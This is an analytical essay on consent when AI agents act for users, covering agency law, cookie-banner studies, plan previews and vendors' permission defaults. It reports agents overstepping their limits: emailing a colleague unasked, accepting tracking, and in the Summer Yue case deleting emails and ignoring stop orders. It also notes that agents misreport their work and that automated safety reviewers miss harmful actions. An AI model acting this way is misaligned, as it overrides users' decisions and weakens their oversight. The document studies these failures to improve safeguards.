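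Garrison's argument for giving surgeons more freedom assumes that the patient is unconscious. The traveller can usually be reached by phone, so an agent that doesn't ask her has a weaker excuse than any of these surgeons. If she is asleep and the last affordable seat is about to go, her position is closer to the patient's. The older *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958) similarly allowed an agent who had no practical way to reach his principal in an emergency to do what seemed necessary to save her from a substantial loss.

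### The flight, the banner and the colleague

| Improvisation | Evidence of what she wanted | Authority | Comparison with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking the $510 flight | She set a budget, and the flight fits it | Probably incidental, unless she insisted on the first flight | Within the general lines of what she agreed to |
| Accepting tracking | Her request says nothing about it | Dismissing the banner is incidental, but accepting is not if the agent could decline | A different sort of act, with no urgency |
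| Emailing the colleague | She shared her inbox so that the agent could find the invitation | Doubtful, since she can supply her own passport number | Time to ask, and consequences she had not contemplated |

Her consent most easily covers the flight. All three accounts of scope would include it if she cared about reaching Lisbon and not about the particular plane. Small details could change this. If the second fare were non-refundable, or if the plane landed in the middle of the night, a sensible human assistant would probably call her first. Her $1,200 limit shows the most she would pay for the whole trip, but not that she would be indifferent between all the options within it.

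The tracking banner is a harder case because the agent had to respond to it to see the fares. If declining would have worked equally well, the agent didn't need to accept to complete the task. The airline might still have a legal argument that the agent's click counts as hers. But European data protection law requires consent to be specific and informed, and hers was neither.

The email goes furthest beyond what she approved. A secretary who had worked with her for years might send it without asking, but would know whether the colleague was a friend or a rival. The agent's message tells him about her trip, encourages him to send a passport number by ordinary email, and can't be unsent. He would also have good reason to think she wrote it. And the agent asked him for something it could have asked her for.

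### What agents do and what users object to

Agents answer consent banners without telling their users. In *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) ran 24,120 trials in which a browser agent with one of six AI models visited mock websites that blocked the page with a cookie banner. When the agents had no instructions about privacy and responded to the banner, they accepted cookies 84.5% of the time. When instructed "You MUST deny all cookies for user privacy", they still accepted 14.4% of the time.

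Some of those acceptances were hard to avoid, because one of the nine banner designs had no decline button. On the plain control banner, agents accepted 92.0% of the time without the instruction and 5.2% with it. Acceptance with the instruction also varied greatly by model, at 46.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. All six models are now old, so current agents may follow the instruction more reliably.

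The effect of the design is more troubling for consent. Without a privacy instruction, cookie acceptance fell from 95.1% when the accept button stood out to 61.8% when the decline button did. The same user had said nothing about cookies in either case, so the agent's answer depended partly on what the website's designer wanted, which makes it poor evidence of what the user wanted.

Users seem to object most to actions that reach other people. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, including finding a payment deadline, comparing internships and emailing a professor. After each task, the students rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. They rated wanting to be asked at 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks.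 They also trusted the agent least with the email, at 3.10.

All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without letting them check it, although most thought the message was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", when a user regrets that the agent went beyond what they would have authorised, despite doing the work competently. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder without telling them.

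The study doesn't quite show that the email was unauthorised, because the task was to draft *and send* it. One student admitted asking the agent to send the message but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Under agency law, that student had expressly authorised the sending. The regret may show that people want a last look before an irreversible step, even one they approved. That is a good reason to build in a pause, but it doesn't prove that their consent failed. The email also had the lowest success rating, so its quality may have contributed to the complaints.

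The stakes alone don't explain the reaction. The students were much more relaxed about the task that Pochampally and colleagues had classed as having the highest stakes, in which the agent picked the final version of an assignment. But the agent didn't submit the file, so the students could check its answer first. The two tasks differ in too many ways to tell whether irreversibility or the involvement of another person mattered more.

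A much larger group also often complains about agents that go beyond or against what the user approved. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and sorted 6,623 reported failures into 23 categories.

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed or expected plan | 11.5% |
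| Worked outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

The first four categories make up more than a third of the complaints. The complaints don't show how often agents misbehave, because people post about whatever annoys or alarms them, and most of the larger forums were about coding. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who expected the most severe failures to be the hardest to notice. Users can hardly object to an improvisation or approve it afterward if they don't know it happened.

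An agent may go beyond even a clear limit. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete. According to TechBriefly (2026), she added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, it began deleting emails and ignored her orders to stop, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it. TechBriefly reports that it deleted more than 200 emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

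Yue said that the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, in which it condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she called moving from the test inbox to the real one a "rookie mistake". On any account of scope, her consent did not cover the deletions. She had stated her intention clearly, and the agent had followed it for weeks. A human assistant might disobey such an instruction but would be unlikely to forget it just because the inbox was large.

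### The cost of asking again

The simplest remedy is to approve less. The traveller could authorise one flight at one price and share only the wedding invitation. Sharing less data may also help the agent do the task. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* reports that removing irrelevant information beforehand raised success by up to 17.9%, although the researchers removed it by hand and so already knew what was irrelevant. Restricting the agent's actions has a clearer drawback, because if her flight sells out, the agent can't book another and she will have to start again.

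The agent could instead ask again when its plan changes. The best evidence on confirming during a task comes from *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers developed a formula that places checks where they should minimise the total time a task takes. It accounts for the chance that each step goes right and the time needed to check the work, find a mistake and redo the steps after it. In their study, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Each person tried both the formula's checks and a single check at the end.

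Checks during the task cut the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early, saved almost nothing when it came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late. The benefit also depended on frequent mistakes. Six of each participant's seven trials contained one, and with an agent that rarely went wrong, most of the checks would only have taken up time.

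The experiment measured efficiency, so it can't show that the checks improved consent. Participants could also redo any mistaken step, which isn't possible with an email already sent to a colleague. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. For the traveller, a check just before the email was sent would be worthwhile even if it slowed the task.

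It is better to interrupt the traveller when the plan changes than on a fixed schedule, because she learns something new from the question. But an agent that doesn't detect that it has left the plan won't ask. Ordinary software outside the AI model could catch some changes by comparing the price, website and recipients with what she approved. It would have flagged the $90 difference and the colleague's address, and she could have answered both questions in a few seconds.

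Mittal and colleagues' survey suggests that users would tolerate some extra questions. Respondents rated the severity of unnecessary permission requests at about 1.9 out of 5, among the lowest of all the failures. However, they were judging a short scenario rather than answering such requests all day.

Limits based on consequences would mean fewer questions for the user. The agent could search and compare freely and spend within a margin the user had set, but would stop before contacting anyone or deleting anything. This matches what Pochampally's students wanted. In Europe, third parties might also be able to check such limits. Rida describes how the EU's digital identity wallet could carry a statement that an agent may spend up to €100 on someone's behalf, which a merchant could verify before making a sale.

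Tracking would be missed, because accepting one cookie banner does little harm, but accepting hundreds could let companies build a detailed picture of the user. Asking her about every banner would be tedious, so a better rule would be for the agent to decline wherever possible and ask only when a site offers no way to refuse.

The remaining drawback is delay. If the agent asks about the $510 flight at three in the morning, the seat may be gone by the time she wakes up. She could decide in advance whether the agent should book or wait if she doesn't answer within ten minutes. The spending limit would have to be enforced outside the agent's memory, since the agent could otherwise lose that instruction, as Yue's agent lost hers.

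## Whether plan previews and dry runs help users understand

If the agent had asked its questions before it started, it would not need to wake the traveller at three in the morning. Several design aids are meant to move those questions to the start, so that what she approves is closer to what the agent will do.

### How the aids work

The simplest aid is a plan preview, a list of the steps the agent intends to take. The agent reads the request and whatever else it has permission to view, writes the list and waits for the user to accept it. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both have a plan mode that works this way. A preview can reveal that the agent has misread the request, for example by planning a trip to Lisbon, Ohio, when the user meant Lisbon, Portugal, but not what the agent will do when a step fails, because the agent hasn't worked that out yet.

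*Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 221 Reddit posts and 14 interviews to sort the failures of web agents by stage. Some agents misunderstood the instruction or divided the task badly, which a preview might show. Others clicked on the wrong thing or got lost when a page changed, and those failures appear only once the agent starts acting.

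Some plans can also be edited. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that first asks a question if the request is unclear, then displays its planned steps. The user can rewrite, add or delete steps, and the agent starts only when she accepts the plan. If the plan fails partway through, the agent writes a new one and asks for her approval again. Editing lets her add preferences that the agent could not have guessed, but it does not reveal risks that the plan leaves out.

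In a dry run, the agent works on a copy of the user's files, or on live websites with its power to pay, send and delete switched off, and then reports what it would have done. This works well for files because a computer can copy a folder exactly. It is less reliable on live websites. An airline's site, for example, may require payment before showing the next page, the fare may change within the hour, and the agent may take different steps in the real run.

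An agent can prepare its changes and list them for the user to approve before any take effect, much as programmers review edited code. The list shows exactly what would change, while a plan describes it only in general terms. A plan to "tidy the desktop" sounds harmless, but a list of pending deletions would have included the folder with fifteen years of family photographs. However, a long list is tedious to read, and the agent can't hold back an action whose result it needs, such as emailing somebody a question.

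The last aid is a period in which the user can undo the agent's action. Gmail can delay sending an email by up to 30 seconds. US rules require airlines to hold a fare or allow free cancellation for 24 hours if the passenger books at least a week before departure. An undo period doesn't show the user beforehand what the agent will do, and it helps only if the user notices the problem in time.

### A five-step preview of the Lisbon trip

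Suppose the agent shows the traveller the plan in the first column.

| Plan preview | What a dry run would add |
|---|---|
| 1. Find the wedding date and venue in your inbox | The invitation, and a list of the other messages the agent opened |
| 2. Choose return flights that arrive by 11 June | Today's flights and fares, which may change before she books |
| 3. Enter your passenger details **(hidden risk)** | The agent has no passport number and would email a colleague to ask for it |
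| 4. Choose a hotel near the venue | The hotel, its price and any cancellation terms the site displays before payment |
| 5. Pay for everything, up to $1,200 | The expected total, but not whether the payments would succeed |

The traveller would probably check the fifth step most carefully because it mentions money, but that step has a spending limit. The third step looks like form-filling, but the agent wrote it before looking for her passport number, so it depends on an assumption that the plan doesn't state. Programmers have the same problem. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports interviews with ten software practitioners, one of whom described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki.

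A dry run would expose the risk in the third step. The agent would reach the airline's form, fail to find a passport number and write to the colleague. The dry run would block the email, and the traveller could then type in the number herself. But it would miss a hidden instruction that appeared on the hotel's page the next day. A dry run also carries some risk, because the agent has to read her inbox to rehearse the first step. If an airline requires a passport number before it quotes a price, the agent must either hand over the real one or stop the dry run.

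### Why users reject more plans than prompts

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That is plausible, since a plan describes the whole job before work starts, while a permission prompt may be the fortieth to interrupt a half-finished job.

The gap could also arise even if people examined plans no more carefully than prompts. A plan contains many actions, so it gives the user more to object to. If she objected to 3% of actions, she would object to at least one action in about 39% (1 − 0.97^16) of plans containing 16 unrelated actions. She might also send a plan back because she wanted the work done differently, rather than because she thought it was dangerous. Anthropic doesn't say what counts as rejecting a plan, so its figures can't be used to distinguish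 these explanations.

Interviews give little support to the first reading. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners. Six skimmed or rushed through plans, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Felder and colleagues also cite HULA, a coding system whose users approved 82% of its plans, so rejection rates seem to depend heavily on the product. A better test would plant a dangerous step in a plan, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands among its prompts.

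### Trust in flawed plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) came close to that test. In the study, 248 people worked with a simulated assistant, built on the now outdated GPT-3.5, on six everyday tasks such as repaying a credit card and booking flights. Three of the assistant's plans were correct and three were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans. All of them said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

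Among participants who couldn't edit, an average of 87% trusted the correct plans, and the same percentage trusted the flawed ones, even though the flawed plans were for the tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier.

One flawed plan covered two currency trades, buying 10,000 euros and selling 5,000 dollars. It put both in one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it made the first trade and skipped the second. At least 80% of participants who couldn't edit the plan trusted it, and the plan failed every time. The flaw was somewhat artificial, because although participants had learned the one-action rule in a tutorial, the plan they read did list both trades. Still, users of real agents know even less about how an agent turns a written step into an action.

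Tasks often failed even when the plan was correct. The plan for a trip to Japan had no mistakes, but the assistant then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When participants couldn't intervene after the planning stage, the assistant got the trip right at most 6% of the time. Across the experiment, 235 of the 717 tasks with a fully correct plan ended with the wrong result.

Letting people edit the plans helped only a little. Their edits raised the currency plan's success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%, but on average made the three correct plans worse. They also found the work more demanding and felt less confident in the plans.

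He and colleagues suspect that plausible plans mislead people into trusting an agent. Every participant in their experiment saw a plan, so the results can't show whether people would have trusted the assistant less without one. The results do show that many people can't tell a good plan from a bad one by reading it.

### What editing is good for

People do use editable plans, mostly to get the result they want. Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and compare aquarium ticket prices at the same time. Seven edited plans to add their own preferences, though three complained that the agent ignored their changes. One participant saw that the agent was taking ticket prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it". Magentic-UI also did better on a standard test when it could consult a user simulated by another AI model,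 but that result is weak evidence about people.

*Cocoa* (2024) compared an editable plan with an ordinary chat window, using the same agent for both. Sixteen researchers used each to explore the literature for their own projects. They edited about a third of the plan's steps. Their median rating for ease of steering the agent was 4 out of 5 with the plan and 3 with the chat, but they found the two about equally useful and easy to use. Seven of them then used the plans for a week and assigned more of the steps to themselves, especially those that required judgement.

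Neither study tested whether people understood the risks. Editing a plan can still strengthen consent, because consent also involves authorising a particular thing. A traveller who changes the fourth step to "a hotel within walking distance, with free cancellation" has authorised the booking more fully than one who just presses "Accept", although she still knows no more about the email to her colleague.

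Asking users questions about a plan might reduce their overreliance on the AI. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI's plan and draft. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, a second had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most and took no more mental effort. Combining the two exercises seemed to add nothing and may have done harm.

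Participants still found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a vendor that chose a design by asking its customers might pick the wrong one. For the Lisbon trip, the better question would be "What does this step assume?" Asking it about the third step might remind the traveller that her passport number isn't in her inbox. But a writing task is much safer than a purchase, and nobody seems to have tested such questions on agents that spend money. Pochampally and colleagues leave building and testing previews of an agent's actions to future work.

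Closer review also takes time. Felder and colleagues built a planning tool that lets developers challenge a plan's assumptions one by one and say how they will judge the result. In a comparison with the plan modes of Claude Code and Codex, 16 developers felt more in control with the new tool but spent longer reviewing.

### What people want to see, and when

*Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Apple researchers, asked twenty employees of a large technology company what they would want from an agent as they watched one work. They typed commands to what they took to be a browser agent, which shopped online or booked holiday homes. A researcher in another room was actually moving the cursor and deliberately made some mistakes, such as choosing the wrong dates.

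Some participants always wanted to preview the agent's plan, to check that it had understood them. Others wanted a preview only for tasks that were long, risky or new to the agent. One wanted the plan to highlight steps such as making a payment, creating an account or changing personal information, and wanted the agent to seek approval for them. Participants also wanted to know when the agent departed from its plan, and to be able to send it back to an earlier step without starting again.

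Several users wanted the agent to interrupt only when something important was at stake. One would let it log in and add a payment method, as long as it stopped "just prior to finish like the final step". Stopping there would let the user catch the wrong hotel, but not the email to the traveller's colleague, which the agent would send much earlier.

These requests came from technology workers who were not risking their own money. The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues also shows that the aid people prefer may not work best. But highlighting risky steps and reporting changes of plan would take little of users' time, and an ordinary preview does neither.

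### Records made afterwards

Some participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues would rather leave the agent alone and read a short summary at the end. Unlike a preview, a record of what the agent did can include the detours. Peng and Li's test suggests that a well-designed record also helps people spot risky actions. If the traveller reads that evening that her agent booked flights for July, she may still be able to cancel them for free. Software outside the agent should produce the record, since agents sometimes misreport what they have done.

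Users can't consent to an agent's action by reading a record of it afterwards, because consent has to come before the act. If a traveller reads in a summary that her agent emailed her colleague, and she doesn't mind, she has forgiven the agent. If it had made a purchase, her later approval might even be legally binding. But the agent still had no permission when it sent the email. If she said nothing, that wouldn't even show that she approved afterwards, since she may never have opened the summary.

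Programmers who accept plans they don't understand often rely on checking the result later. That can be reasonable for code, because they can usually restore the previous version before anyone uses the new one. It is a bad habit with an agent that sends email, because the recipient may read the message before the user checks it.

Records are more useful for the next task. Before another trip, the traveller would at least know what "Enter your passenger details" might involve and could forbid the agent from contacting anyone.

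## Who decides when users keep the default setting

A traveller who has read the record of one trip may change her agent's settings before the next, but many users never open the settings. For them, the default determines which actions the agent takes without asking. The vendor chooses the default and can change it later, as Anthropic did for Claude Code in August 2026. Vonk (2026) had already chosen the new setting for himself, but pointed out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

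### Why defaults stick

Researchers usually give three explanations for why people keep default settings. Changing a setting takes effort, and people read a default as advice from whoever set it. The default also becomes the reference point for judging the alternatives, so changing it feels like giving something up. Switching from manual approval to automated review may feel like losing control, while switching the other way may feel like losing time.

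The best-known evidence comes from organ donation. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein compared European countries where people count as donors unless they object with countries where donors must sign up. By that measure, 99.98% of Austrians had consented, but only 12% of Germans. They also asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be a donor. 82% agreed when being a donor was the default, 42% when not being a donor was the default, and 79% when they had to choose without a default.

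In an opt-out system, people count as organ donors unless they object, so someone can be a donor without having decided to be one. Arshad, Anderson and Sharif (2019) compared 35 countries and found no significant difference in deceased donation rates between opt-out and opt-in systems. One likely reason is that doctors in many opt-out countries still ask the family, because not objecting is weak evidence of what the dead person wanted.

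Pension defaults affect what people do with their money. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees automatically. Participation was 49% among people hired in the year before the change and 86% among those hired after it. But about three in five of the later participants kept both the default contribution of 3% of pay and the default fund, which was very cautious. Some of them would probably have saved more if they had chosen for themselves.

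*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. If half of people would choose an option when it isn't the default, an effect of that size would raise the share to roughly 77% when it is. Results varied far more between studies than the interval suggests. Most studies found a positive effect, several found no statistically significant effect, and two found that people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Effects were larger when people took the default as a recommendation or as the status quo.

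In Claude Code, one keyboard shortcut changes the mode, so the effort of switching can't explain much of why users keep the default. It probably matters more that they treat the default as a recommendation, since they reasonably assume that Anthropic knows more than they do about its agent's risks. A user who keeps the default for that reason has, in a sense, decided to defer to Anthropic. A user who doesn't know the setting exists hasn't decided anything, but the vendor couldn't tell the two apart from its records.

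### How Claude Code's default changed

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced automated review on 24 March. Until then, Claude Code's default was to ask users to approve every file edit and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Anthropic called that default "purposefully conservative". Automated review began as a preview that customers on the Team plan had to turn on, and Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. It became generally available on 10 July.

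On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start with automated review from 14 August. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed that day that the change had taken effect. Large organisations and people using Claude Code through cloud providers had to opt in at first. According to Anthropic's current documentation, recent versions start interactive sessions with automated review on every plan. The company told users different things depending on what they had done before.

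| The user's situation | What happened | How to decline |
|---|---|---|
| She had never set a mode | She saw a notice, and new sessions started with automated review | Switch during a session, or save manual mode as her default |
| She had set a different mode | Her setting stayed, and she might see a question asking whether to switch | Answer no |
| Her organisation had set a mode | Nothing changed | Not needed |

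In a terminal, the notice appears once, at the top of the first session in the new mode. In VS Code, it stays on screen until the user dismisses it. The notice links to documentation warning that automated review "does not guarantee safety". Anthropic gave only this notice to users who had never made a choice and asked those who already had, although asking the first group mattered more for consent.

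The change then spread beyond programmers. On 22 October, Anthropic wrote that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week. Anthropic's *Release notes* had no entry for this change as of 6 November, although the company may have told users inside the apps. The notes for Claude Science, its research app, listed a similar change on 21 October and included instructions for turning it off.

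Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* shows how a default can conflict with the vendor's own advice. Automated review is the default in the browser agent's newer side panel, but the guide tells people to "stay close" or consider manual approval when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. That advice covers an agent emailing the traveller's colleague, but she would see it only if she opened the guide. Claude in Chrome refuses purchases and permanent deletions in every mode, so those protections don't depend on her reading the guide.

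### Users who had already loosened their settings

Many programmers had stopped approving each action long before August. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule allowing shell commands. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules almost as broad. About 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These figures overlap, and the 62% appears to include people who did either only once.

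For many of these users, the new default was stricter than what they had. Automated review sets aside the broadest standing rules until the user leaves that mode, so it now checks commands that used to run unchecked. But a user who had saved "no checks" as her default kept it unless she agreed to switch, while someone who had left the settings alone and read every permission prompt lost most of those prompts without being asked.

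### What other vendors chose

In May 2026, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also made automated review its recommended default. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, new users can no longer select "Ask Every Time", but they can get the same result by using an empty list of pre-approved commands.

OpenAI kept the user as the default reviewer. *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex works freely inside the current folder, but by default it has no network access and must ask before going beyond those limits. According to OpenAI, users of the ChatGPT desktop app have to enable automated review in the settings before it appears in the permissions menu. OpenAI has the same commercial reasons as Anthropic to reduce interruptions. It has written that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for authorisation.

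The data company Snowflake also has an agent, CoCo. Snowflake's *Permission modes* lists automated review only as a preview, alongside "Default Approvals" and a mode that skips approval entirely.

| Agent | What happens by default | Who reviews riskier actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | File reads and edits in the project mostly go ahead | An AI model |
| Cursor | Pre-approved commands run, and others run in a restricted environment where possible | An AI model |
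| Codex | Work inside the folder goes ahead, without network access | The user |
| Snowflake CoCo | The agent pauses for confirmation | The user |

The vendors had access to similar research on tired users and still chose different defaults, so the choice doesn't follow from the evidence alone. Codex's approach shows that prompts can also be reduced without automated review, because an agent confined to one folder with no network connection can do less damage, whoever reviews its actions.

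Cursor moved some existing users to Auto-review in a more questionable way. In *Run mode not respected*, Boudreaux describes choosing a setting that let the agent run only listed commands without asking. When the agent asked to run something else, the prompt included a ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review". Clicking "Run" without unticking the box approved that command and changed the setting for all later ones. A company representative called the box "an intentional nudge" but conceded that it was not "clear enough on consent".

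In another forum thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user reported that the agent had started running commands without approval and that one command had deleted a database. The user then changed the setting back at least ten times without knowing why it kept reverting. A company representative replied that the new mode was safer for most people, who click "Run" without thinking.

If most people click "Run" without thinking, the box is a poor way to get consent, because their clicks can't show that they agreed to a new setting. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in Planet49 (2019), a case about a pre-ticked box on a lottery website. It held that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent to cookies, since nobody could tell whether the user had noticed it.

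### A decision nobody took, or better protection

On one reading of the Claude Code change, Anthropic made a decision about risk for people who had never made it themselves. A programmer who kept the original setting had agreed at most to an agent that would ask for her approval. After the switch, an AI model approved most actions in her place, though she was still responsible for the results under the terms. Failing to press a key is not an intentional authorisation, so Faden and Beauchamp would not count it as informed consent.

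But Anthropic chose the original default too, and few users had consciously adopted it. The objection is stronger if it concerns how much each default lets the user decide. Manual approval gives her a chance to refuse each action, whether or not she uses it. Automated review removes most of those chances, and she has to know about the setting to get them back.

On the other reading, users who approve every prompt lose very little when the prompts disappear, because they never used the chance to refuse. They gain an automated check that works even when they aren't watching. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, this check caught far more of the commands than the human testers did. The charge of paternalism is also weak, because users can switch back whenever they like.

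The benefit varies between users. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. The company called the mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. The default replaced the user's own answer with an AI model's guess about what she had agreed to, and most of the misses the company examined came from that guess. The check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as permitted. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

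### The flagged sessions

Anthropic's other main evidence comes from real use in May and June 2026. The company took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to have their data analysed. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, defined as at least as bad as deleting records from a live database, appeared without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. The gap persisted at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

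These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs overall. Suppose there are equal numbers of manual and automated sessions, and the safety systems flag 1,000 of the manual ones. At 6.3%, 63 of those would contain serious harm. If the systems also flagged 1,000 automated sessions, 24 would contain serious harm at 2.4%, and automated review would look much safer. But if they flagged 3,000 automated sessions, 72 would contain serious harm, and automated review would be slightly more dangerous overall despite its lower percentage.

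The ranking would reverse if the systems flagged automated sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as the others, and Anthropic doesn't report how often they flagged each kind. Harmless flags might be more common under automated review, for example if a blocked command could trigger one. However, Anthropic says that automated review lets Claude work for longer without interruption. Longer sessions have more opportunities for harm, so a comparison per action might favour automated review even more.

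Automated review was also still optional in those months, and the people who chose it may have been more experienced or had less to lose. Anthropic designed and ran the comparison, and it benefits when agents work for longer. Anthropic reports that business users of the mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes. The result may still be right, and it agrees with the controlled experiment. But the comparison and the experiment support a claim about the average programmer's safety, not about consent, because a programmer can be safer without having agreed to anything.

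### Forcing a choice and varying the default

A vendor could avoid choosing for users by making everyone pick a mode before the agent starts. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied a company that required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its pension plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up on their own initiative. The paper concluded that requiring a choice works best when people want very different things and tend to put off deciding, while a good default works better when most people want roughly the same thing.

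Agent users differ a lot. One may be experimenting on a spare computer while another is changing a hospital's records, which favours asking them to choose a setting. But a new user may not know what either mode does, whereas an employee has some idea of whether she wants to save for retirement. Yan's experiment with standing rules is also discouraging, because most people chose to be asked and then approved most of the overreach they were asked about. A forced choice would give the vendor better evidence that the user had picked the setting, but it wouldn't necessarily make her safer.

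Users have less to do when defaults vary by task. On launch, Codex checks whether the current folder is under version control, which keeps earlier copies of files. If it is, Codex recommends letting the agent edit files. Otherwise it recommends read-only access, because mistakes are harder to undo without those copies. Claude Code keeps manual approval as the default for organisations that have applied its settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Snowflake recommends its ordinary approvals for unfamiliar projects, untrusted material and overnight tasks, even though an overnight task may then wait until morning for approval.

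For the Lisbon trip, the default could require the agent to get approval before contacting anyone new. Ordinary software could enforce this by checking whether the traveller has written to an address before.

### A duty to justify the default

The law could require vendors to show that their choice of default was reasonable. American pension law offers a model. Under rules issued in 2007, an employer that puts workers' savings into a default fund is protected from claims over losses only if the fund is of an approved type, workers get notice beforehand and every year, and they can move their money. The employer must still choose and monitor the fund prudently. A cautious fund like the one in Madrian and Shea's study now generally qualifies for only the first 120 days.

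A similar rule for agents would let a vendor hold users responsible for what happened under a default only if the vendor had justified that default. Anthropic would meet part of this requirement. It published its evidence a week before the August switch and gave users an easy way to switch back. It also had outsiders attack the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and the check's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

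It would do less well on the October change, because evidence about coding is a weak basis for a default that also covers actions such as sending email. Anthropic says the data in its August article are specifically about Claude Code, though it used the findings to strengthen automated review across its products. According to its release notes, its apps can now do things like send email through a Microsoft account, and a sent email is harder to undo than a code change.

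Vendors could object that such a duty would slow improvements, since keeping an old default would be easier than defending a new one. To prevent that, the duty should cover existing defaults too. A vendor that still asked users to approve every action would have to show that users read the requests, which would be difficult for any product whose users approve 97% of them.
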